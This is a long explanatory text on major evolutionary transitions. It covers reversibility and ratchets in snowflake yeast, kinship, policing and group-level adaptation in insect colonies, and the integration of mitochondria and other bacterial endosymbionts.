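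A tangle could in principle consist of many small clusters stuck together, which would bring back the problems of aggregation. To test this, Bozdag and colleagues mixed red and green versions of an evolved strain and grew them together for five days. All 70 clusters they examined had a single colour. But when they crushed clusters and let the pieces grow side by side on a solid surface before returning them to liquid, 31 of 101 clusters contained both colours, compared with 1 of 110 for the ancestor. Tangled branches can evidently trap cells from other clusters, so the clusters' high relatedness now depends partly on growing in a shaken liquid.

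### A change that lasted but could reverse

In *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025) followed ten of these populations for 1,000 days, the five that could not use oxygen and the five that could live with or without it. The ancestor had two copies of each chromosome. By day 50, most cells in all ten populations had four, and the extra copies were still there on day 1,000, almost 5,000 generations later.

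This was surprising, because yeast with four copies usually loses the extra ones within a few hundred generations in the laboratory. Tong and colleagues considered whether the cells had evolved a way to keep the larger genome stable, or whether selection for size had kept removing cells that lost chromosomes. Doubling the genome makes cells larger and longer, which makes the clusters larger. When the researchers built four-copy yeast and let it compete with two-copy yeast under settling selection, the four-copy yeast's share rose from 53 to 82 per cent in three days.

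To decide between the two explanations, the researchers took yeast from day 1,000 and grew 40 populations for 70 days on agar, where smaller clusters do better. The amount of DNA fell in 22 of them, and nine returned to roughly the two-copy level. They also passed strains through 28 rounds in which a single colony founded the next round, which leaves little room for selection. Eight of the ten evolved strains lost a considerable amount of DNA in at least one of these tests. Selection for larger clusters had therefore maintained the larger genome, which had not become more stable.

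Macroscopic size was just as easy to lose. On agar, the large-clustered yeast occasionally produced colonies of a different shape, and cells from these colonies formed only small clusters in liquid. In 24 of 25 such cases, the number of copies had changed for at least one chromosome, and usually for only one or two. These strains had lost the large size that evolved over hundreds of days, but they still formed clusters, which was the change that came first.

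### How a ratchet works

In *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity*, Libby and Ratcliff (2014) proposed that some traits act as ratchets, raising a cell's fitness inside a group but lowering it if the cell returns to living alone. As these traits accumulate, returning to single-celled life becomes less and less advantageous. The long cells of snowflake yeast are a likely example, since they do worse than round cells when they live alone.

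Another example, described in the Santa Fe Institute's summary of the article, is the raised rate of programmed cell death. Losing a few cells may help a cluster produce more offspring, but single cells get no such benefit. If 2 per cent of them died in each generation, their lineage would be 40 per cent smaller after 25 generations than one without such deaths. As a general rule, according to NASA's *How did multicellular life evolve*, a trait is a stronger ratchet the more it makes cells rely on one another.

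In 2016, Libby and colleagues turned the idea into a model. Cells live either in clusters or alone, and the environment sometimes favours clusters and sometimes single cells. A cell has a fitness of 1 in the environment that favours its way of life and 0.9 in the other. Mutations then raise the fitness of cells in clusters, by an amount s in the environment that favours clusters and by s/5 in the one that favours single cells. A ratchet mutation also lowers the fitness that the same cell would have alone by s in both environments. The table shows the effect of three mutations with s = 0.03, which is close to the average in the model.

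| | Groups favoured: cluster cell | Groups favoured: lone cell | Lone cells favoured: cluster cell | Lone cells favoured: lone cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| After three mutations without a ratchet | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| After three ratcheting mutations | 1.09 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

In the last row, a cell that leaves its cluster is slightly worse off even in the environment that used to favour single cells. The change in environment no longer matters, because leaving is a disadvantage in either one. After only two ratcheting mutations, single cells would still have an advantage of 0.03, but they would need more than three times as long to take over as they would have at the start.

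In each round of the simulations, the population grew from 100 to 100,000 cells and then shrank back to 100. The researchers let clusters evolve in an environment that favoured groups, then switched to one that favoured single cells and measured how long single cells took to make up 99 per cent of the population. With ratchets, clusters that had evolved for longer before the switch also lasted longer after it, whereas without ratchets the length of the first period made little difference. In some runs with ratchets, clusters were still present after 300 rounds. But when single cells started with an advantage of 0.5 instead of 0.1, ratchets made no visible difference in the time available. Ratchets take time to build up, so an early and severe change of conditions can still end group life.

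The model also assumes that a mutation that helps a cluster harms a lone cell to exactly the same degree, but real mutations could do less harm, or none. A ratcheting trait can also evolve backwards, so it reliably prevents a return to single-celled life only if it is hard to lose. A yeast cell that left its cluster with a long shape and a doubled genome might do badly at first, but Tong and colleagues' results suggest that its descendants could lose both traits within a few hundred generations.

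### Making the way back rarer

Libby and colleagues describe a second kind of ratchet, which leaves the fitness of lone cells alone and makes the mutations that produce them rarer. Suppose that each division of a cluster cell yields 2 − p cluster cells and p lone cells on average, and that lone cells leave no descendants while conditions favour groups. After t divisions, one cluster cell has given rise to

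2 × (2 − p)ᵗ⁻¹ cells

This number is highest when p is zero. After 100 divisions, a lineage with p at 0.01 is only 61 per cent as large as one that never produces lone cells. Selection therefore favours a lower rate of return to lone cells as long as groups do better. The two kinds of ratchet also reinforce each other. When lone cells do worse, a lineage gains more by not producing them, and when it produces fewer, its clusters have more time to accumulate further adaptations.

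Selection on the *Pseudomonas* mats had the opposite effect, because single cells founded each new mat. Snowflake clusters reproduce by breaking apart, without needing single cells. How a group reproduces affects how easily its cells can go back to living alone.

The researchers set up a strong ratchet of this second kind at the start of the long yeast experiment by using yeast that lacked *ACE2* altogether. A gene with a small error can regain its function through another small mutation, but a missing gene cannot easily evolve again. The persistence of clusters for 1,000 days is therefore weaker evidence of evolved stability than it may seem.

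### Ratchets and entrenchment

Entrenchment occurs when an early change becomes more harmful to undo as later changes come to depend on it. Ratchets can cause entrenchment, but it can also happen without them. In the second row of the table on ratchets, lone cells are no worse off than at the start. But where groups do well, a cell that leaves its cluster now loses 0.19 instead of 0.10, because it gives up the improvements made since then. If the environment changes, most of this protection disappears, and a cell gains 0.08 by leaving. Ratcheting mutations would have turned that gain into a small loss.

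The two ideas also call for different experiments. To find a ratchet, a researcher compares a trait's effect on cells in groups with its effect on cells alone. To measure entrenchment, the researcher reverses the same early change at different points in a lineage's history and checks whether later reversals do more damage. With snowflake yeast, this would mean restoring *ACE2* after 100, 500 and 1,000 days.

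Peter Conlin, who also worked on the ratchet model, and his colleagues have studied entrenchment in digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. They found that division of labour among cells helps entrench multicellularity. This makes sense because a specialist that leaves its group has to take up tasks that other cells had been doing for it. The somatic cells of *Volvox carteri* are an extreme case, since they would have to regain the ability to reproduce. Some worker insects have similarly lost the ability to mate, and some symbionts have lost the genes for living outside a host.

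Snowflake yeast has little division of labour apart from its dying cells, and its cells can still separate. Bozdag and colleagues restored one copy of *ACE2* in yeast that had evolved for 600 days, to get single cells whose stiffness they could measure. The rest of the machinery for separating mother and daughter cells still worked after about 3,000 generations in clusters.

### Lineages that went back

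Simple multicellularity has been lost several times. Baker's yeast is single-celled, but it belongs to a group of fungi whose distant ancestors grew as multicellular filaments, and several other lineages of fungi have independently become yeasts. Some single-celled cyanobacteria probably also had filamentous ancestors.

Given this history, selection in the yeast experiments might merely have revived an old ability. Ratcliff and colleagues showed that snowflake clusters differ from the filaments that the same yeast can form when it starves. Filaments consist of stretched cells and appear under particular conditions, while snowflake clusters form whether food is plentiful or scarce. The clusters also arise from the loss of a gene, not the return of one. Still, yeast might have inherited other features that make group life easier. The experiment in which *Chlamydomonas* evolved groups under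 attack from rotifers is better evidence that a lineage can become multicellular for the first time, because nothing in the family tree of the volvocine algae suggests that its ancestors were multicellular.

Other species switch between single cells and colonies without evolving. The green alga *Desmodesmus subspicatus* forms colonies when it detects chemicals from the water fleas that eat it. Libby and colleagues report that single cells displace the colonies when the predators are absent. Because the alga still spends much of its time as single cells, selection should act against traits that severely harm them, so it is unlikely to accumulate strong ratchets.

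The best-known laboratory reversals are the smooth cells of *Pseudomonas*. Snowflake yeast seems more stable. Ratcliff and colleagues grew three populations for 35 transfers without settling selection and saw no single-celled strains take over, even though single cells should have had an advantage of about 10 per cent. But the test was so short that single-celled mutants could have been present without anyone noticing. If the yeast divided about five times a day, as in the later experiment, the descendants of one such mutant among a billion cells would have made up only about one in every 5,000 cells by the end.

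"Irreversible" can therefore mean three things. Conditions may only have continued to favour the group, as with the doubled genome, which lasted 950 days under selection for size but began to disappear within 70 days without it. Mutations back to single cells may hardly ever occur, as in yeast without *ACE2*. Or such mutations may occur but produce cells that fail in every environment they can reach. This third meaning is the strongest and fits animals best. Mutations that free a cell from the body's control are common enough to make cancer a frequent cause of death, but the cells die with their host, except in the few cancers that spread between animals.

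## Insect colonies: kinship, policing and when a group maximises fitness

In an insect colony, as in a body, most members work and only a few reproduce. But the cells of a body are clones, and most colonies are families with a mother and one or more fathers. Because colony members differ genetically, they have more to gain from competing with each other than the cells of a snowflake yeast cluster do. Biologists have used colonies to work out how a transition can happen without clonality, and what makes a group a fitness-maximising unit.

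### Helpers and permanent workers

In some species, such as hover wasps, offspring may stay at the nest and help their mother, but she can still breed without them. Species with obligate eusociality are at the other end of the range. Their workers are committed to that role early in development and can never leave to found colonies of their own.

Workers in these species differ in how much of their reproductive capacity they have lost. Bumblebee workers still have the organ in which queens store sperm. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Workers of some ant species have no ovaries. In the higher termites, workers and queens depend on each other, because workers cannot produce offspring and queens cannot rear their own.

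*Revising the Superorganism* recounts why William Morton Wheeler, who called insect colonies superorganisms in 1911, treated them as individuals. His reasons were that a colony acts as a unit, develops, does not merge with other colonies and, in some species, is the unit that reproduces. Later biologists extended the word to any group for which selection between groups outweighs selection within groups.

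In 2018, Jacobus Boomsma and Richard Gawne objected to the wider use. They argued that the important step is lifetime commitment to a caste, which they called a point of no return. Unlike a helper that can still mate, a worker that never develops this ability cannot leave when conditions change. Caste commitment is therefore a stronger barrier to leaving than the ratchets in snowflake yeast, whose cells can still live alone.

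### One father for life

Bees, wasps and ants are haplodiploid. Females develop from fertilised eggs and have two sets of chromosomes, while males develop from unfertilised eggs and have one set, from their mother.

When a queen mates with a single male, all their daughters inherit the same genes from him because he has only one set. These make up half of a worker's genes. The other half come from the queen, and each of these has a one-half chance of also being in a given sister. A worker's relatedness to a sister is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. A brother has no father, so he can share only the genes that the worker got from the queen, and her relatedness to him is ½ × ½ = 0.25. Her relatedness to her own son or daughter would be 0.5.

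Under haplodiploidy, a worker is more closely related to her sisters than to her own offspring, but less closely related to her brothers. If the queen has equal numbers of sons and daughters, a worker's average relatedness to them is 0.5, the same as to her own offspring, so haplodiploidy alone does not explain why she raises siblings. Termites, which have two sets of chromosomes in both sexes, have the same average relatedness to their siblings, with no difference between brothers and sisters.

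This equality is the basis of the monogamy hypothesis, which Boomsma set out in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality* (2009). In the version of Hamilton's rule that compares siblings with offspring, the two relatedness values cancel, leaving B > C. A helper then passes on more of her genes if the siblings she raises even slightly outnumber the offspring she gives up. For this to favour permanent workers, the two values must stay equal for the queen's whole life. A termite queen keeps the same partner, and a queen bee, wasp or ant mates only at the start of her adult life.

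The advantage shrinks quickly as the queen mates with more males. Half-sisters share genes only through their mother, so their relatedness is 0.25. If n males father equal numbers of daughters, a worker's average relatedness to a sister is 0.25 + 0.5/n.

| Fathers in the colony | Relatedness to a sister | Relatedness to a brother | Average for siblings | Siblings she must raise for each offspring given up |
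|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | More than 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | More than 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.275 | More than 1.82 |

The biologist Edward O. Wilson held that insects live in colonies because it benefits them individually, and that high relatedness is a consequence, as Scientific American reported. In *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues (2008) tested this against the view that kinship came first by comparing how often females mate in 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants. These species belong to eight lineages that became eusocial independently. They found that the ancestral females in all eight lineages mated with a single male, and that mating with several males always evolved later.

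This is what the monogamy hypothesis predicts. The evidence would be weaker if nearly all the solitary relatives of these insects also mated once, because eusocial lineages would then have inherited single mating whether or not it helped eusociality evolve. But West and colleagues point to another pattern that fits the hypothesis. Many birds and mammals help to raise young in groups where females mate with several males, and none of these species has evolved obligate eusociality. Single mating is not sufficient, though, since helping must also produce more young than breeding alone.

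### Workers that destroy other workers' eggs

Honeybee queens mate with many males, so a present-day worker lives mostly among half-sisters. She can still lay male eggs, and she is twice as closely related to her own son (0.5) as to a brother (0.25). This would seem to expose the colony to the kind of conflict that mating with one male was supposed to limit.

Yet multiple mating also gives workers a reason to stop one another from laying. A worker's relatedness to another worker's son is half her relatedness to that worker. Her relatedness to the son averages 0.375 with one father, 0.25 with two and 0.15 with ten. With more than two fathers, a worker is less related to other workers' sons than to the queen's. She would do best genetically by laying eggs herself and destroying those of other workers. Because this is true of every worker, few of their eggs survive.

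Workers may also destroy each other's eggs in colonies where the queen has mated only once, even though relatedness alone would favour sparing them. This can happen if egg-laying by workers lowers the colony's output enough.

In a 2006 *Nature* paper, Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared the honeybee and nine wasp species. Fewer workers laid eggs in species where nestmates destroyed workers' eggs more effectively. In colonies without a queen, where policing largely breaks down, fewer workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related. Kinship therefore restrains workers, but in colonies with a queen, enforcement accounts for much of their apparent altruism.

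West and colleagues conclude that policing in honeybees is so efficient that selection favours workers that do not try to reproduce. This matches Frank's model when futile attempts to reproduce carry a penalty. A worker incurs such a penalty when she lays eggs that others will eat, because she could have spent that effort on the queen's offspring.

### How much policing matters

Although policing occurs in honeybees, West and colleagues give it only a limited role in transitions within a species. Obligate multicellularity began only in clones, and eusociality only in monogamous families, and West and colleagues see little or no competition to suppress in such groups. They also doubt that complete suppression evolves easily, because each further increase in policing tends to bring a smaller benefit, so selection may favour an intermediate level.

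They make an exception for haplodiploid insects, in which differences in relatedness to brothers, sisters, sons and nephews create conflicts that termites lack. They argue that monogamy can take such a species to obligate eusociality, but that completing the transition requires another step, such as multiple mating followed by policing. The exception is large, because leaf-cutter ants and honeybees are haplodiploid, and they are two of the three kinds of colony listed as completed transitions (the third is higher termites).

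Boomsma went further in a 2022 book, arguing that conflict played almost no part in the origin of colonies because helpers were equally related to siblings and offspring. In his view, permanent workers arose in families that no outsider could mate into, the transition was complete once those workers existed, and policing evolved later.

Bourke (2023) replies in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* that a worker's ancestors faced three decisions, and only the first was free of potential conflict. The table gives the ancestors' relatedness to the young that each choice would produce, assuming a single father. Where there are two figures, the lower is for termites and the higher is for bees, wasps and ants.

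| Decision | If she serves the colony | If she does not | Who has a different interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and help, or leave and breed | Siblings, 0.5 | Own offspring, 0.5 | None of the other workers |
| Develop into a worker or a queen | A sister's offspring, 0.25 or 0.375 | Own offspring, 0.5 | The queen and adult workers |
| Give up mating, or keep the ability and perhaps replace the queen | Siblings, 0.5 | Own offspring, 0.5 | The queen and other workers |

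The second decision produces the surplus queens in *Melipona* bees. Bourke thinks that in many other species adults could control what the larvae became, so the conflict would seldom have had visible effects. In the third decision, the worker neither gains nor loses on average, but a replacement would give the old queen grandchildren instead of children, and the other workers nieces and nephews instead of siblings. In a clone, every figure in the table would be 1, so none of these conflicts would arise.

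Boomsma argues that the third conflict never occurred, because outsiders could not mate into the ancestral families. Bourke doubts this. Females of many solitary bees and wasps mate near the nest, and workers of bumblebees and some wasps still have an organ for storing sperm. Both facts suggest that workers gradually lost the ability to mate, but the evidence is inconclusive because an organ can persist after it stops being useful.

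Bourke also proposes how conflict could have declined as colonies grew. In a large colony, any one worker has little chance of replacing the queen, so she gains less by staying able to mate. Less conflict makes the colony more productive, which lets it grow further. This feedback would help explain how helping stayed worthwhile, even when the environment varied, for the many generations that permanent castes need to evolve.

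Part of the disagreement is about what "policing" means. *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* (2013) counts growth from a single cell and early separation of the germ line as policing, because both prevent competition among the parts. If policing includes these, it matters in every transition to multicellularity. If it means only acts such as eating eggs, West and colleagues are right that many transitions happened without it. Bourke's argument holds under either definition. Monogamy can explain why daughters began to help, but it does not remove their conflicts over who becomes a queen or who lays the eggs that become males.

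### Six links between selection and design

Caste commitment bears on mutual dependence, the first condition in West and colleagues' test. The second condition, negligible conflict, is harder to state precisely. In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen asked when biologists could justifiably treat a group as if it were trying to maximise its own reproduction.

They began with the idea of a maximising agent from economics. Such an agent has a set of possible strategies and a goal, and a strategy is optimal if no other achieves the goal better. Here the agent is the group, its strategy consists of its traits, and its goal is to have as many offspring as possible. One could describe any group this way, so the description proves nothing by itself. Gardner and Grafen accept it only if it correctly predicts which genes spread. They require six links:

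1. If all groups are optimal, no gene is expected to change in frequency.
2. If all groups are optimal, no rare mutant can spread.
3. If all groups fall equally short of the optimum, no gene is expected to change in frequency.
4. If all groups fall equally short of the optimum, at least one possible mutant can spread.
5. If groups differ in how close they are to the optimum, each gene's expected change equals its covariance with the groups' relative fitness.
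6. If no gene is expected to change and no mutant can spread, all groups are optimal.

The argument then depends on the within-group term of the Price equation, because the success of groups alone cannot predict which genes spread while selection within groups continues. This term is a covariance between the members' genes and their fitness, so it is zero if either does not vary. Members of a clonal group do not vary genetically. When competition within a group is completely repressed, members may differ genetically, but all have the same expected number of offspring.

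The rule for the two groups of ten in the first section can illustrate link 2. Each member left 2 offspring, plus 5 times the fraction of cooperators in its group, minus 1 if it was a cooperator itself. A group does best if all its members cooperate, and each then leaves 6 offspring. Suppose all groups have reached this optimum when a cheat arises by mutation.

| Group in which the cheat lives | Offspring of the cheat | Does cheating spread from rarity? |
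|---|---|---|
| Nine cooperators and one cheat, free competition | 6.5 | Yes |
| Ten identical cheats | 2 | No |
| Nine cooperators and one cheat, equal shares | 5.6 | No |

In the first row, the cheat spreads even though every group was optimal. A biologist who treated the groups as agents would therefore make the wrong prediction.

Gardner and Grafen prove all six links for clonal groups. For groups with complete repression of competition, they prove links 1, 2, 3 and 5. Link 4 can fail because an improvement may require several members of one group to carry a new gene, and rare mutants may never end up together. Link 6 depends on link 4, so it can fail too. If members differ in both genes and expected fitness, none of the six links is guaranteed.

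High relatedness is therefore not enough. Sisters with a relatedness of 0.75 still differ genetically, so selection can act among them unless something equalises their reproductive prospects. Policing brings honeybee colonies close to the ideal. Gardner and Grafen think most colony-level traits in honeybees can be understood as serving the colony's reproduction.

Bees can have equal prospects without having equal numbers of offspring, for example if a fair lottery decides which of them becomes queen. Fair meiosis gives genes equal prospects in the same way. A colony with sterile workers may still not maximise fitness, because the queen and workers can be in conflict over how many males to raise. In a haplodiploid family with one father, workers are three times as related to sisters as to brothers, while the queen is equally related to her sons and daughters.

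Gardner and Grafen also conclude that a colony's needs as a maximising agent cannot explain how policing evolved, because the colony becomes such an agent only after something has suppressed internal competition. Workers destroy eggs because of how closely they are related to the males that would hatch, and what benefits the workers need not be best for the colony.

### Colonies with sterile workers

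The 2009 model treated all group members as interchangeable, which left out the division between queens and workers. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) added this division. In its model, each colony has one queen and a fixed number of sterile workers. Only the queen reproduces, so selection within the colony is impossible.

All six links hold whether the colony's traits depend on the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both. If workers' genes matter, the queen must share some of them, since otherwise a gene that made workers better at their jobs would not reach the next generation, but any relatedness above zero is enough. This helps explain why queens in many obligately eusocial species could later evolve to mate with several males. Once workers are sterile, lower relatedness no longer leads them to compete over reproduction,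 and extra mates may supply sperm for a larger workforce.

The links fail if workers lay eggs or the colony has several queens, because selection then acts within the colony again. Few real colonies have a single queen that does all the reproducing. According to Twyman and Gardner, researchers have found this only in some stingless bees and some ants. Their model also has no separate sexes, so it cannot include the conflict over raising males. It shows that sterility removes competition over who reproduces, but not whether the castes' interests align in everything else.

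### Right answers for the wrong reason

In *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, Okasha and Paternotte (2012) accept Gardner and Grafen's method but dispute their ranking of clones above groups with equal shares. The ranking depends on whether "no gene changes in frequency" refers only to genes that are present or to any gene that might be present.

In a clonal group, some members could leave more offspring because they happen to get more help. No existing gene would spread within the group, because all members have the same genes, but if those members also carried a neutral mutation, it would spread. So clonality is not enough if possible genes count as well as existing ones. Okasha and Paternotte show that the links then hold exactly when all members of a group have equal fitness.

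If only existing genes count, link 5 can fail for groups with equal shares instead. For example, a population might consist of groups of four asexual insects of types A and B, where some groups are AAAA, equally many are BBBB, and the rest are AABB. If the mixed groups do best and the two pure kinds do equally well, groups differ in fitness but neither type becomes more common.

Okasha and Paternotte also question whether the failure of link 4 distinguishes groups from individuals. An improvement in a single animal may also need several mutations at once, and the corresponding proof for individuals assumes that such mutants can arise. Twyman and Gardner avoid the problem by introducing whole groups of a new type, which might migrate from elsewhere. They suggest that this could restore the missing links for groups with equal shares.

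A deeper objection goes back to George Williams's 1966 contrast between a fleet herd of deer and a herd of fleet deer. A herd may escape predators well only because each deer runs fast to save itself. Similarly, clonal aphids that ignore one another could satisfy Gardner and Grafen's links without doing anything as a group. Okasha and Paternotte say that the links would then hold for the wrong reason.

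One proposed test is to imagine changing a gene in some members of a group, so that the members are no longer alike. They have a common fate if something still equalises their success, and merely identical fates if each member's success depends only on its own version of the gene. The solitary aphids would fail this test, but a colony with perfect policing would pass.

This objection is sound if the six links are used as a complete definition of a superorganism. The links specify when the success of groups is enough to predict selection, but a group can meet that condition without having any trait that evolved because it helped the group.

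### Organisms by degree

In 2009, Queller and Joan Strassmann instead defined an organism by what its parts do, as a unit with high cooperation and very little conflict. Both are matters of degree, and a group can do well on one and badly on the other. Aphids that ignore one another have little conflict but also little cooperation. The cells in a *Dictyostelium* fruiting body cooperate more, but some cheat. A honeybee colony does well on both, though not perfectly, since some workers lay eggs.

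The scale fits the aphids better than the six links do. It can also include groups of unrelated partners, because it does not depend on how the parts came to cooperate. But biologists would have to find a way to compare very different kinds of cooperation, and any cut-off between organisms and other groups would be somewhat arbitrary.

Gardner and Grafen's strict conditions are also a matter of degree in practice. They acknowledge that every real species probably has some selection within groups. Biologists treat a mouse as a maximising agent even though it may carry genes that cheat in meiosis, and Gardner and Grafen would allow the same for colonies whose internal conflict has a negligible effect. They reject only the inference that any response to selection between groups makes the group an agent. In the example of the two groups, selection between groups made cooperation more common,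 but neither group was anything like an organism.

Caste commitment offers a sharper boundary, but it cannot replace a measure of conflict. In some species with permanent castes, workers cannot go back to a solitary life, yet they kill their own queen in disputes over who produces the males.

### Unity of purpose

Gardner and Grafen note that an organism's adaptations all appear to serve the same purpose. Okasha later called this "unity of purpose" and treated it as a condition for describing an organism as an agent. If some of an organism's traits had evolved to counteract others, no single goal would explain them all.

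If a colony has unity of purpose, describing it as an agent can add predictions to the facts about relatedness and policing. For example, a biologist can work out how many foragers the colony should send out to produce the most new colonies, and predict that it will send out that number. Without unity of purpose, there is no single answer to what the colony should do.

West and colleagues give the ant *Formica exsecta* as a mixed case. Biologists can treat its colonies as single agents when studying how they forage or dispose of refuse. But the queen and workers conflict over the ratio of males to females to raise, so to predict that ratio, biologists have to treat them as separate agents with different goals and ask which has more control.

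However, conflict over one trait may also make undisputed traits worse for the colony, according to theoretical work cited by Twyman and Gardner. In Bourke's example, workers that expect to lay their own eggs may change how much other work they do. So before treating a foraging ant colony as an agent, one would need to check that conflict over reproduction does not also affect how much food the workers bring back.

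## Mitochondria and other captured partners: transitions between species

A worker ant passes on copies of her genes by raising siblings, but the bacterium that became the mitochondrion could not do the same by helping the archaeon that took it in. The two were about as distantly related as two living things can be.

Such partners can still share an interest through vertical transmission, in which a host's offspring get their symbionts from their parent rather than from the environment. The symbiont then spreads only if its host reproduces. Fisher contrasts *Buchnera*, bacteria that aphids pass to their offspring, with the rhizobia that fix nitrogen in the roots of beans and clover. Rhizobia reach new plants through the soil, so a strain that feeds on its plant and fixes little nitrogen can still leave many descendants.

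### From bacterium to mitochondrion

The capture, more than 1.5 billion years ago, is the most disputed step. On one view, the host was already a predator that engulfed bacteria and failed to digest one. William Martin and Miklós Müller proposed in 1998 that the host was instead an archaeon that lived on hydrogen from the bacterium and gradually enclosed it. Biologists also disagree about whether complex cells had most of their other features before they had mitochondria. Capture does not have to begin as cooperation. *Induced endosymbiosis between a fungus and bacterium reveals a shift from antagonism* points out that bacteria that cause disease inside cells can already enter them, survive there and evade their defences.

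The later steps are much better supported, at least in outline. Mitochondria arise only from other mitochondria, and a dividing cell passes some to each daughter. Many of the bacterium's genes moved to the host's nucleus. When a symbiont breaks open, fragments of its DNA can end up in the host's chromosomes. A transferred gene can replace the original only if the host expresses it and the protein gets back into the symbiont. After that, mutations can destroy the symbiont's own copy without doing harm, and the copy eventually disappears.

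Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues (2024), in *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*, describe how proteins get back into mitochondria. Most of these proteins start with a short sequence that marks their destination. Receptors on the mitochondrion's outer membrane bind this sequence, and the protein passes through one channel in the outer membrane and another in the inner one. This machinery allowed hundreds of genes to move to the nucleus. Mitochondrial genomes now encode at most 66 proteins, whereas those of free-living bacteria usually encode thousands.

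How protein import began is unclear. Bacteria have channels that send proteins out, but these can't simply run in reverse. Researchers once thought the inner channel descended from a bacterial amino acid transporter, but later studies did not support this, and its ancestor remains unknown. The main outer channel has no identifiable bacterial ancestor either. Both channels existed before the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes, so no living species preserves an intermediate version. Biologists therefore look for the early stages in bacteria that moved into cells more recently.

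### Inheritance from one parent

Vertical transmission aligns a symbiont's evolutionary interests with its host's, but it doesn't stop symbionts in the same host from competing with each other. Most animals and plants inherit mitochondria from only one parent, usually the mother, which limits this competition.

Suppose a mutant mitochondrion copies itself so fast that it takes over any cell it shares with normal ones, but its carriers have 10 per cent fewer offspring. Normal pairs leave two surviving young. If both parents pass on mitochondria, a carrier that mates with a non-carrier leaves 1.8 young, all of them carriers. While the mutant is rare, the number of carriers grows by 80 per cent per generation, and it would still grow if carriers lost almost half of their offspring. If only mothers pass on mitochondria, a carrier mother leaves 0.9 daughters and a carrier father passes on no mutant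 mitochondria, so the mutant dies out.

Baker's yeast inherits mitochondria from both parents. Some strains carry damaged mitochondrial DNA that can no longer support respiration but copies itself very effectively. When such a strain mates with a normal one, nearly all the offspring can end up with the damaged DNA.

In the terms of Frank's model, inheritance from one parent keeps relatedness among a cell's mitochondria close to 1. A similar argument applies to living bacterial symbionts. The model in *Microbial warfare and the evolution of symbiosis* shows that hosts can benefit from making their symbionts more closely related, because different strains waste resources on poisoning each other. But earlier theory suggests that bacteria may make the most poison at intermediate relatedness, in which case a host with very mixed symbionts could increase the poisoning by raising relatedness slightly.

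Inheritance through mothers creates a different conflict, over sons and pollen. Most flowering plants make both seeds and pollen, but their mitochondria usually travel only in seeds. In cytoplasmic male sterility, a mitochondrial gene stops the plant from making working pollen. The plant can then put more resources into seeds:

| | Seeds | Offspring fathered by its pollen | Offspring that inherit its mitochondria | Copies of a given nuclear gene passed on |
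|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal plant | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Male-sterile plant | 110 | 0 | 110 | 55 |

(The last column assumes that each offspring has a one-half chance of inheriting the gene.) The mitochondrial gene spreads with any gain in seeds, while a nuclear gene with the same effect would spread only if the number of seeds more than doubled. Selection therefore favours nuclear genes that restore pollen. Many of these restorers encode proteins that enter the mitochondria and block or destroy the sterility gene's RNA, so the import machinery also helps police the mitochondria. As in the hybrid flies with old sex-ratio distorters, crosses between plant populations can separate the mitochondria from the matching restorers and bring back male sterility.

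Some *Wolbachia*, bacteria that insects inherit from their mothers, similarly bias their hosts' young towards females. These conflicts, like the one over the t haplotype in mice, concern only a few traits, so a plant cell still counts as a fitness-maximising unit in most respects.

### Partners at intermediate stages

Four younger partnerships, all between hosts and bacteria that the hosts pass to their offspring, show how far integration can go. The figures come from Sørensen and colleagues.

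| Symbiont and host | Age in millions of years | Genome in millions of DNA letters | Host proteins found in the symbiont | Working genes moved from symbiont to nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Buchnera* in the pea aphid | Over 100 | 0.64 | 1 | None |
| Chromatophore in the amoeba *Paulinella* | 90–140 | About 1 | Hundreds | About 60 |
| Nitroplast in the alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* | About 91 | 1.4 | Over 350 | None found |
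| Diazoplast in the diatom *Epithemia* | 12–35 | 2.5–3.0 | 6, perhaps only at its surface | None |

Aphids feed on plant sap, which is poor in essential amino acids, and *Buchnera* supplies them. *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts* notes that aphids can't survive or reproduce without *Buchnera*. Both partners carry out steps in making the amino acids, and they seem to exchange mostly small molecules. Researchers used antibodies to locate one aphid protein, RlpA4, inside *Buchnera*, and the gene for it came from a bacterium other than *Buchnera*. A broader survey found no host proteins reliably concentrated in *Buchnera*, but it detected only 1,940 of the aphid's 34,616 predicted proteins and could have missed some.

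The chromatophore of *Paulinella* descends from a photosynthetic cyanobacterium, and the evidence that it imports proteins from its host is especially strong. Researchers blocked protein synthesis in either the host or the chromatophore, and found that the host makes two small parts of a light-capturing complex, which then join parts made by the chromatophore. Later surveys found hundreds of imported proteins, most of them encoded by genes that were originally the host's own. The long ones carry a targeting sequence of about 200 amino acids, but the short ones have no obvious targeting sequence. Imported proteins seem to arrive through the host's secretory pathway, which cells use to export proteins, so their route differs from the one into mitochondria.

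The nitroplast also began as a cyanobacterium, known as UCYN-A. It can no longer photosynthesise, but it fixes nitrogen for the alga and receives carbon compounds in return. In *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga*, Coale, Loconte and colleagues (2024) argued that it had become an organelle. Their published data compare proteins in isolated nitroplasts and whole cultures, by day and by night. More than 350 proteins from algal genes were more abundant in the nitroplasts. Many of these fill gaps in the nitroplast's own chemistry, and 62 per cent carry a similar extension at the tail end. The researchers found no fragments of this extension in their samples, which suggests that the cell cuts it off during import. X-ray images from the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley also showed that the nitroplast divides in step with the alga's other organelles.

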